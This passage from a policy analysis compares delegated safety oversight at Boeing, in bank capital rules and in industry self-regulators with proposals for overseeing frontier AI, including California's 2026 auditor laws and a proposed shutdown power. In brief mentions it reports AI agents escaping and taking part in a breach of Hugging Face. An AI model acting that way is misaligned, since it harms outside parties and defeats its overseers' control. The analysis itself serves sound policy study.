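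The record is good evidence that delegation can work, but weaker evidence for the form Boeing used. For much of those 20 years, the FAA appointed individual designees directly. While Boeing was using ODA, regulators grounded two of its models, the 787 in 2013 after battery fires and the MAX in 2019. Better engines, training and air traffic control may also have hidden a decline in certification quality. The FAA's figures cover only flights in the United States, so they would have excluded both MAX crashes.

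A more demanding approval process might not have caught the problem either. Boeing certified the MAX as a modification of an existing aircraft. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked experts whether treating it as a new design would have made it safer, and they said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the modification route had exempted the aircraft from many newer safety rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought a full review might have helped, but the FAA would still have depended on Boeing to tell it about the redesign and a test pilot's slow reaction.

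The best-supported criticism is therefore that the FAA delegated the review of a new, powerful system before understanding it, and relied on representatives who had no duty to report bad news and some reason to fear doing so. This criticism does not extend to all delegation.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like Boeing, AI developers know more than the government does about what they build, compete against rivals' schedules, and can influence how closely others examine a change by how they describe it. Boeing presented MCAS as part of an old system, and a developer could likewise call a much more capable internal agent an update to an existing tool.

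An approval can also become outdated. The version of MCAS that crashed two aircraft was more powerful than the one Boeing had first assessed, and an AI model can likewise change after its assessment if the company keeps retraining it. AI models change faster than aircraft, so a rule requiring a new assessment after each major change would matter more for AI and be harder to apply.

Boeing underestimated the danger even though it probably had stronger incentives to be careful than an AI developer, which would bear little of the harm it caused. The crashes killed its airline customers' passengers, and the grounding stopped deliveries of Boeing's best-selling aircraft.

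The comparison with AI is weakest on safety standards. Regulators and engineers have spent decades agreeing on standards for aircraft, including how likely a dangerous failure may be and how quickly a pilot should respond. Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, which could be checked against an assumed four seconds. There is no such standard for how fast AI research may safely accelerate. Anthropic uses a doubling as its threshold, but the company set that threshold itself.

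The FAA can also refuse to approve a design, ground a fleet or limit monthly production. A company does not need any US agency's approval to train a frontier model or use it internally. Without an approval requirement, giving a developer's employees an ODA-style role would accomplish little, because the government would have no approval to withhold if those employees found a problem.

Finally, crashes are visible. Two MAX aircraft crashed in similar circumstances, investigators recovered flight data, and other countries could act because the plane flew in their airspace. A dangerous acceleration inside an American AI company might not cause an accident until much later, and foreign regulators would have little power over a model the company used only internally.

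## What happened when supervisors relied on banks' own risk models?

The FAA let Boeing's employees judge whether an aircraft met government standards. From the late 1990s, bank supervisors went further and let large banks use their own risk estimates to set part of the standard they had to meet. The riskier a bank estimated its holdings to be, the larger the safety margin it had to keep. The results are easier to study than those of aircraft certification because banks make thousands of numerical estimates, and later events show which were too low.

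### Why banks must hold capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, which it does not have to repay. If a bank has lent €100 million, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million from shareholders, it can lose €8 million before its depositors are at risk. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives a higher return on their money. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue give depositors and lenders little reason to charge a risky bank higher interest. Capital rules are meant to make a bank's owners bear more of the cost of failure (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

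The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, drafts common capital rules that its members write into national law. Its 1988 agreement, Basel I, sorted assets into a few broad classes, each with a fixed risk weight. A company loan had a weight of 100%, so at the minimum ratio of 8%, a €100 million loan needed €8 million in capital. Loans to a stable utility and a struggling retailer had the same weight, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to the retailer without raising more capital.

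Market risk is the possible loss on the bonds, shares and currencies that a bank trades. The Basel Committee (1996) let banks measure it with either a standard method or their own models, if the models met supervisors' conditions. In the United States, the OCC (1996), which supervises national banks, required the banks covered by its rule to use their own models.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, extended the idea to loans. A large bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. If the weight was 50%, the capital needed for the €100 million loan fell to €4 million. Supervisors had to approve every model, and many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

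### From value at risk to a capital charge

Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely over a set period. If a bank's ten-day value at risk at 99% confidence is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of 100. The BIS, an institution in Basel that hosts the committee, published the formula for the capital charge in January 1996:

C = max(V₁, k × V₆₀)

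V₁ is the previous day's value at risk, V₆₀ is the average over the previous 60 business days, and k is at least 3. Both figures use a ten-day period and 99% confidence.

Suppose a bank's one-day value at risk averages $40 million. Banks typically multiply by √10 to get a ten-day figure, here about $126 million. The charge is three times that, or $379 million. If a revised model lowers the one-day figure to $30 million, the charge falls to $285 million and the bank has $95 million to use elsewhere. The previous day's figure matters only if it is more than three times the average, as it might be after a sudden shock.

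The bank can get the lower figure without selling anything. If its daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, its one-day value at risk is 2.33 × σ, where σ, the standard deviation, measures how widely the results vary. If σ is $17.2 million, value at risk is $40 million. A bank that estimated σ from a calmer period might get $12.9 million and report $30 million for the same holdings.

To discourage low estimates, supervisors back-test a bank's model by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank loses more than its one-day value at risk. An accurate model should produce two or three in a year of 250 trading days. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the penalties. With four or fewer exceptions in a year, k stays at 3, and it then rises in steps to 4 at ten exceptions.

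In the example, that penalty is weak. If σ is really $17.2 million and the bank reports $30 million, it should expect about ten exceptions a year, enough to raise k to 4. Its charge would then be $379 million, the same as with an honest report, and the bank would have had the use of $95 million in the meantime. A 10% understatement would be harder to catch, because the bank would have four exceptions or fewer a little more than half the time. A bank with five or more exceptions also faces closer scrutiny and higher compliance costs. But all of these penalties come later, and a bank that is short of capital gains the most from a delay.

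### Different estimates for the same borrower

Germany introduced Basel II in stages. Forty-five banks adopted the model-based approach, but supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's default estimates could determine its required capital for some loans but not for others. A company that borrowed from two of these banks might have one loan of each kind. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar.

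Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. This reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%. Across all the model-based loans, banks put the average probability of default at 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of borrowers defaulted in each year from 2008 to 2012. Using the actual default rates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks also charged an average of 8.8% interest on these loans, compared with 7.9% on their others, so they seem to have priced in risks that their reported estimates left out.

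In 2010, banks underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Their estimates for existing borrowers barely changed when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Without alleging fraud, Behn and colleagues compare the effect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

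In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used supervisory records to compare 15 banks’ default estimates for 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same loan at the same time. The gap was as large as one percentage point, compared with a median estimate of 0.7%. This gap could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

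The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, and it was stronger for private companies, whose finances are harder for outsiders to check. These findings suggest that banks with little capital weren't just more optimistic. The weaker banks' estimates also explained the interest rates they set less well, which fits the theory that a more biased expert's report conveys less information.

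Trading gives faster feedback, because a bank learns within a day whether its loss exceeded its estimated value at risk. Begley and colleagues studied 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the estimate on 1.17 more days in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 days per quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk and still exceed it on only one day in 100, so greater risk-taking alone cannot explain the increase. Weaker banks' estimates also responded less to recent market swings, which suggests that these banks chose convenient assumptions about volatility.

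Banks just past the limit of four exceptions later had almost five times as many exceptions as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues think this is because banks past the limit had already faced much of the penalty for getting caught. With only 16 banks, that comparison is less reliable than the main result.

### Understatement or shared error

Many models would have failed in 2007 even if every bank had been honest. From 2002 to 2006 the 16 banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter, far below the 0.63 expected from an accurate model, so their estimates were if anything too cautious. From 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52. Banks typically estimated volatility from the past one to three years, which in mid-2007 had been calm. The 1996 rules required only one year of data. A doubling of volatility would then have given an honest bank about eight exceptions a quarter until its data reflected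 the change.

A calm past leads every bank in the same market to underestimate risk, but banks differ in their incentive to understate it. The studies use that difference to separate the two causes of low risk estimates.

| Comparison | Expected if banks only shared an error | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker banks in the same quarter | Similar numbers of exceptions | More exceptions at banks whose equity had fallen |
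| Two banks' estimates for one borrower | No link to whether the estimate determines capital | Estimates 22–29% lower when it does |
| German loans in recession and recovery | Error shrinks as bad years enter the data | Banks underestimated defaults in every year to 2012 |

A bank can also report low risk by choosing among acceptable methods. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varies systematically with the simulation method a bank uses and the amount of past data it includes. Banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. An auditor who checked only whether a bank had followed the rules might approve all these choices.

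Comparisons between banks and penalties can reduce deliberate understatement of risk, but they do little about an error that everyone shares. An independent auditor using the same data from a calm period would probably make the same mistake.

### Bear Stearns met its requirements

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme that let large investment banks use their own models to calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses if they accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. The firms also needed a group-wide supervisor to avoid restrictions on their operations in the European Union. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the commission approved four of the five firms it directly supervised, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them. It assigned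 a three-person team to monitor each firm.

By its own figures, Bear Stearns met its capital requirement until it collapsed in March 2008. The rules required capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. But its total assets were about 33 times its capital, so a loss of about 3% on them would have wiped the capital out. A firm with that little capital could meet the 10% requirement if its risk weights averaged around 30%, because $100 of assets would then count as only $30.

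SEC staff knew that the bank's mortgage holdings had grown beyond its internal limits, that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that it had not updated its models as conditions changed. Yet they did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. An expert who worked on the inspector general's audit concluded that staff acted as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while the bank kept its capital ratio above 10%. Passing that test made it harder for an official to argue that the bank was in danger.

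It is uncertain whether better supervision would have saved the bank. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, blamed a loss of confidence in which lenders refused to lend even against good collateral, which neither the programme nor the Basel rules had allowed for. A former head of the division that ran the programme instead blamed inadequate capital and a lack of limits on debt. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim that poor oversight caused the collapse. The SEC ended the programme in September 2008, and Cox said that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

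### Northern Rock's models

On 29 June 2007 the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) told Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, that it could use its own models under Basel II. Northern Rock expected the change to leave it with spare capital, and on 25 July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In August the markets where it borrowed much of its money froze. On 14 September the Bank of England announced emergency support, and customers queued to withdraw their savings.

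Northern Rock failed because it could not renew its own borrowing. The models estimated whether homeowners would repay their mortgages, so even perfect estimates would not have revealed that danger. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FSA for letting the bank weaken its balance sheet while the FSA itself was worried about liquidity, the ability of banks to obtain cash.

The bank had also understated its mortgage arrears. In 2010 the FSA fined former executives over figures that left out almost 2,000 troubled loans. But those omissions did not cause the funding markets to freeze, and correcting them would not have replaced the lost borrowing.

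### Stress tests, floors and resident examiners

In a supervisory stress test, officials describe a bad economy and estimate what each bank would lose in it. In 2009 US regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Using the same scenario for every bank shows which ones are unusually optimistic, and the scenario can include a crash missing from recent data. The test cannot account for a danger that supervisors have not thought of.

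A floor limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The Basel Committee's 2017 revision of Basel III, the successor to Basel II, sets the floor at 72.5% of risk-weighted assets under the standard methods. If those methods imply €8 billion in capital for the whole bank and the bank's models imply €4 billion, the bank must hold €5.8 billion. Lowering its risk estimates further would not reduce that requirement. But the floor makes the requirement less sensitive to real differences in risk, which was the problem with Basel I. Behn and colleagues think simpler rules with less discretion may still work better.

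Large American banks also have resident examiners, government staff based permanently at the bank. They can question employees and learn about a new model before its results appear in a quarterly report, but they may not follow up on what they learn. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a model that cut one investment unit's reported value at risk by about half. The bank had told the OCC about the change, but the agency's roughly 65 examiners there did not challenge it in time. The unit's trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

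Supervisors may also be lenient with their own country's banks. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 exercise in which the European Banking Authority pressed banks to strengthen their capital. Banks raised their reported capital substantially by reducing regulatory adjustments, without a matching rise in equity or any reduction in risk. The practice varied widely between countries, which suggests some national authorities tolerated it.

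Today's rules still allow approved models, but with tighter limits. The 2017 revision withdrew the most flexible approach for loans to large companies and banks. For trading, a 2016 Basel Committee standard replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The European Union began applying most of these changes in January 2025 but postponed the trading rules. The UK set January 2027 as its main starting date.

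The largest American banks must already meet the higher of two capital requirements, the standard one and the one based on their own models. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models to set capital for credit risk, but after banks objected to the wider plan, the regulators set out to revise it.

### When examiners knew about the weaknesses

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although its examiners had identified many of its problems. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Its published accounts showed that by the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion in equity. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion.

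The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, about three times as many as at its peers. Examiners had criticised its liquidity planning in 2021. In August 2022 Federal Reserve staff began preparing an enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The review blamed weaker rules for banks of that size and a supervisory culture that required too much evidence and consensus before acting.

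In 2022 the bank's own model also put its interest-rate risk above internal limits. Managers then assumed that depositors would leave their money for longer, which lowered the measured risk without changing what the bank owned. The examiners saw that risk management was weak but underestimated how quickly this could destroy the bank. When the bank failed, they still rated its handling of market risk as satisfactory.

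A stress test might not have helped much either. The bank was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024, and the main scenario in the 2022 test assumed very low short-term interest rates. But the bond losses were public, and the examiners had already put their concerns in writing. A deadline for the bank to raise capital or reduce its risk would probably have achieved more than further disclosure.

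### What carries over to AI thresholds

An AI developer that measures itself against its own safety threshold has much the same incentive as a bank that measures its own risk. Anthropic would need costly security if it reached its factor-of-two threshold, so a reading just below two would save it money. The bank studies suggest that any bias would come mostly from the choice of baseline, test or survey question, and much less from invented data. The bias would probably be strongest at companies that could least afford the precautions.

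Officials could look for this bias as Plosser and Santos did, by comparing estimates of the same thing. They could ask several developers to estimate how much a common set of AI tools speeds up the same research tasks. A developer whose estimates were always the lowest would have to explain why.

Back-testing would be harder for AI developers than for banks. A developer could record a range for its next model's test score before training ends, and a regulator could count how often the result fell outside it. But a trading bank provides about 250 checks a year, whereas a developer that trains five models provides five. If each range should contain the result 90% of the time, an honest developer would still have at least one miss in five about 41% of the time. Three or more misses would be much stronger evidence, since an honest developer would have that many less than 1% of the time, but the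 regulator would have the full count only after all five models existed.

Developers may also share an error, because they use similar benchmarks and none has records from a period of fully automated research. Their agreement that the danger was low would be reassuring only if their tests could detect that danger. A regulator could adapt the stress test by asking each company to show how its security and monitoring would cope if research suddenly tripled in speed.

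Capital can absorb losses from a cause that nobody predicted, whereas the security measures tied to an AI threshold help only against the kinds of danger they were built for. Bank supervisors can also inspect internal records and order a bank to raise capital, and they have long records of defaults to check its estimates against. AI regulators have no comparable record of how faster research translates into harm.

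Floors would be the hardest remedy to copy for AI. A bank supervisor can set one because the standard method gives a rough measure of risk without using the bank's model. Computing power could be the rough measure for AI, since it is fairly easy to verify. But a floor based on computing power would miss a developer whose research sped up through better methods on the same hardware.

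## Can an industry body carry knowledge to public authorities?

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees to check Boeing, and bank supervisors relied on each bank's own models. A government can instead rely on a self-regulatory organization, which a whole industry runs. The organization sets rules for its members, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules, sometimes under a public agency's supervision.

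The members supply what the agency lacks by sharing data, lending staff who know the work, and paying for inspectors. They have some reason to want honest inspections, because one company's misconduct can lead to lawsuits and new laws that affect them all. The agency can concentrate on checking the industry body, and can overrule it if it becomes too lenient. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the scheme is a compromise between moving the knowledge to the authority and moving the decision to the people who have the knowledge.

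### Stockbrokers and the missing eighths

The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of American securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and police their members. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the SEC, wanted the government to hold its own power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees roughly 3,300 firms.

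A firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends its business. FINRA can demand records and testimony from members without going to court, and can fine, suspend or bar them. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can inspect it or remove its officers.

These powers did not prevent a scandal on Nasdaq, a stock market that the NASD both owned and policed. Nasdaq dealers bought shares at one price and sold them at a higher one, earning the difference, called the spread. They could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of them. Quotes for similar stocks on other exchanges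 used the full range of eighths. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay at least $250 in spread, compared with $125 if competition narrowed the spread to one eighth of a dollar.

Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Within days, dealers in Microsoft, Intel and several other large stocks began quoting odd eighths, and their spreads fell by nearly half. In 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case with 24 dealers. The SEC censured the NASD for failing to police the dealers, who had too much influence over its disciplinary work. The NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary.

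Two academics, not the NASD or the SEC, discovered the pattern, using quote data that anyone could buy. There is no comparable public record of what happens inside an AI developer, so a similar failure there could last much longer.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 threatened every American utility that ran a reactor. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to watch each plant's operators for around two weeks. The team reports to the utility's management, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings confidential but has compared plants in front of the assembled chief executives, so they know whose plants are performing poorly.

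Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also requires the owners of every reactor to contribute if the cost of an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the damaged plant's own insurance. They can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion across the industry.

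*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the top executives soon left. INPO understood the problem before the shutdown, but the owner listened only because the regulator had acted.

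American reactors have since had far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. Peer inspection can also miss serious damage. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole the size of a football into the reactor lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC noticed before workers there found it in 2002.

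### A chemical code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. During the 1990s they largely assessed their own compliance, outside verification was optional, and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

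Many chemical companies did not belong, so Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did.

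A company that expects trouble may join for protection, so members' slower progress doesn't prove that membership caused it. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which tried to correct for this, also found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16%. The same economists found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

These results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and brings bad publicity to the whole industry, while slightly more pollution mostly harms the neighbours. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which followed escapes by its agents, fit the same pattern.

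### When members obey, and when they punish

A little arithmetic shows why INPO and Responsible Care performed so differently. Suppose that following the body's rules costs each member c a year. A member that ignores them bears some extra accident costs of its own, A. It also makes harsh new legislation more likely. If everyone cheated, the probability of that legislation would rise by T, and if one of n members cheated it would rise by T/n. The legislation would cost each member R. Finally, the body catches a cheat with probability p and imposes a penalty F. A member obeys if

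A + T × R / n + p × F ≥ c

Suppose c is $10 million, A is $2 million, T is 50% and R is $100 million. In an industry of five companies, a company that cheats raises its own expected cost from legislation by $10 million. Accident costs bring the total to $12 million, which exceeds c, so each company obeys even without penalties. In an industry of 150, the cost from legislation falls to about $0.3 million. The body then needs an expected penalty of at least $7.7 million, or a fine of about $15 million if its inspectors catch half the cheats. Without a public threat, the body needs an expected penalty of $8 million even in an industry of five.

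The members must also be willing to pay for inspectors and vote for penalties, which they will do if another member's cheating hurts them. In the five-company example, one company's cheating costs each of the other four $10 million through the threat of legislation. On Nasdaq, however, wide spreads raised every dealer's profits at the customers' expense, so the dealers had little reason to stop each other from quoting them. Some harassed colleagues who quoted narrower spreads.

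| Condition | NASD, early 1990s | INPO | Responsible Care, 1990s | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible public threat | SEC, but slow to act | NRC can shut a plant | Some, after Bhopal | Weak in Washington, stronger in California |
| One member's failure costs the others | No, they gained from wide spreads | Yes, by law and through public opinion | For accidents, hardly for pollution | Partly through public opinion, not by law |
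| Right to inspect | Yes | Yes | Optional outside checks | None for an industry body |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | Peer pressure and insurance costs | Expulsion possible but unused | None |
| Few members | No, thousands | Yes, dozens | No, well over 100 | Yes, fewer than ten |

### How AI developers compare

There are few frontier developers, so each would have much to lose from legislation that its own conduct provoked. But it is hard for a small group to expel a member. If a six-member body expelled OpenAI, the body would lose much of its evidence and authority, and OpenAI could keep training models. Expulsion works for FINRA because an expelled firm can't legally keep trading.

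The threat of government action varies in strength. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reported that companies would "self-police" under the White House accord. The accord had some effect, since OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside evaluators supported its commitments under it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is unenforceable, so the FRONTIER Act would be a much more credible threat if it passes.

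In California, the attorney general is already suing OpenAI, and Governor Gavin Newsom took an 85-page plan for tougher state rules to Washington on 18 November, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan" (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

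One developer's accident already causes some trouble for the rest. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, other companies faced questions about their own tests. But California sued only OpenAI, and no law makes Google or Anthropic pay for OpenAI's mistakes. A scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act could make them pay. Suppose each of six developers had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, and each owed $2 billion after a catastrophe at any of the others. Each developer would then pay an average of $100 million a year for its rivals' accidents, so it would have reason to want good inspectors in its rivals' offices. It would care about a rival's faster research only to the extent that it thought the speed made an accident more likely.

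The closest thing to an industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempted misuse, and dangerous capabilities. This can be useful because a way of getting past one model's safeguards often works on another. But the forum resembles Responsible Care in the 1990s more than it does FINRA or INPO, because it can't inspect or fine its members and no public agency approves its rules.

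### What California's two laws allow

California has begun to build a system of private verifiers without an industry body to run it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which republishes a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the state's general approach as trusting companies that hold much of the expertise while public bodies verify their claims. But California's SB 53 requires no independent audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with potential verifiers.

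The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". If one of them certified a company's model, the company would have gained immunity from civil lawsuits over harm the model caused. By June 2026 the bill had shrunk considerably. It instead proposed a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

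The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the commission nor the immunity. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 covers a wider group, requiring anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the agency from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

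| | Final laws | State recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire a checker? | No | Yes, large frontier developers |
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | Possibly the state |
| What can the checker see? | What the developer agrees to show | Sufficient access to the models |
| Who receives the findings? | The developer | State regulators, unredacted |
| Can the checker punish a developer? | No | No, but the state could order a shutdown |

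An independent verification organization (IVO) must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on its own methods, governance, funding and qualifications. It can redact that report to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. A registered auditor gives its findings to the company it audited. Neither law requires or clearly forbids an auditor to tell the state what it found, so whether it may do so will depend mostly on its contract.

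AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor has broken the act, but not if they report something alarming at the developer. An auditor who learned of an acceleration could therefore comply with both laws without telling the state.

The laws still have some value. An audit report must list gaps in the auditor's evidence and access, so anyone who obtained the report could more easily recognise a superficial audit. The state can also withdraw an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest or poor work. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that this could reduce a company's liability. A developer would have more reason to commission an audit if it expected a good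 result.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that when Newsom signed the laws, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not simply grade its own homework. Under the final texts, a company still decides whether to be assessed by anyone else. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary.

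Within days, Newsom ordered faster implementation. The agency must now publish its IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law requires, and open the registry during 2027 instead of 2029. Newsom also asked a group of experts what should come next. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they recommended that licensed organisations assess models throughout development, which would bring voluntary checking much closer to regulation. Under their proposals, the state could also halt a model immediately if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then go to court.

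Two proposals concern acceleration directly. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and that the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the second as a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature passes them.

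One of the experts, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, has long argued for a more ambitious role for private checkers. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and governments would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required results.

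That plan works only if the government can measure the results. Officials can count how often a self-driving car crashes, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a regulator had kept research at a safe speed or had just been lucky. Companies would then tend to choose the regulator that required the least of them.

### Capture, cartels and newcomers

Auditors may become too close to the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, because they want to keep working with them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigation used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An auditor that would have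 to replace such help from its own budget might hesitate to anger the donor, though free credits don't prove bias and METR did publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI.

AB 1405 bars an auditor from seeking a job with a company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred the auditor from taking such a job until a year after the audit, but the final text lets the auditor start negotiating as soon as it ends. If state officials assigned auditors, as the recommendations suggest they consider, a strict auditor would have less to fear from an unhappy client. A compulsory industry body has a similar advantage over competing auditors, since its members can't leave for a more lenient one. Its members can still pressure it collectively, which is why FINRA's board now has more public representatives than industry ones.

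The Nasdaq case also shows how a body of competitors can shelter a cartel. Public oversight does not always prevent this. For decades, stock exchanges fixed the commissions their members charged, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision protected the practice from antitrust law.

With AI, however, the reformers want some coordination, and a body that enforced a slowdown would restrict competition on purpose. Congress could permit only the agreement to slow down, require a public agency to approve its terms, and leave the companies exposed to antitrust suits if they also discussed prices or customers. This would be safer than a general antitrust exemption, though a slowdown alone might still let the leading companies keep prices high.

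Established companies could use the body against newcomers, for example by setting rules that only companies with large legal departments could follow. The agency could reject such rules and exempt smaller developers until they reached a given size. SB 813 requires the state to consult startups where appropriate, but its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, and these engineers are more likely to come from firms that can spare them. AB 1405 raises the same concern about auditors. It lets licensed accountants meet several of its requirements through their existing professional standards, while a small technical group like METR would have to meet the new ones.

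American courts also limit how much power a legislature can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a public commission decided. FINRA is closer to the second arrangement, but in 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

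Designers of an AI body could avoid much of this risk by letting it inspect and recommend while officials make the binding decisions. That would slow the response to an urgent danger. California's proposal avoids the delay by giving the emergency power to the state. SB 813 hardly raises the problem, because its IVOs have no power over anyone who doesn't hire them.

### Would the body see the evidence?

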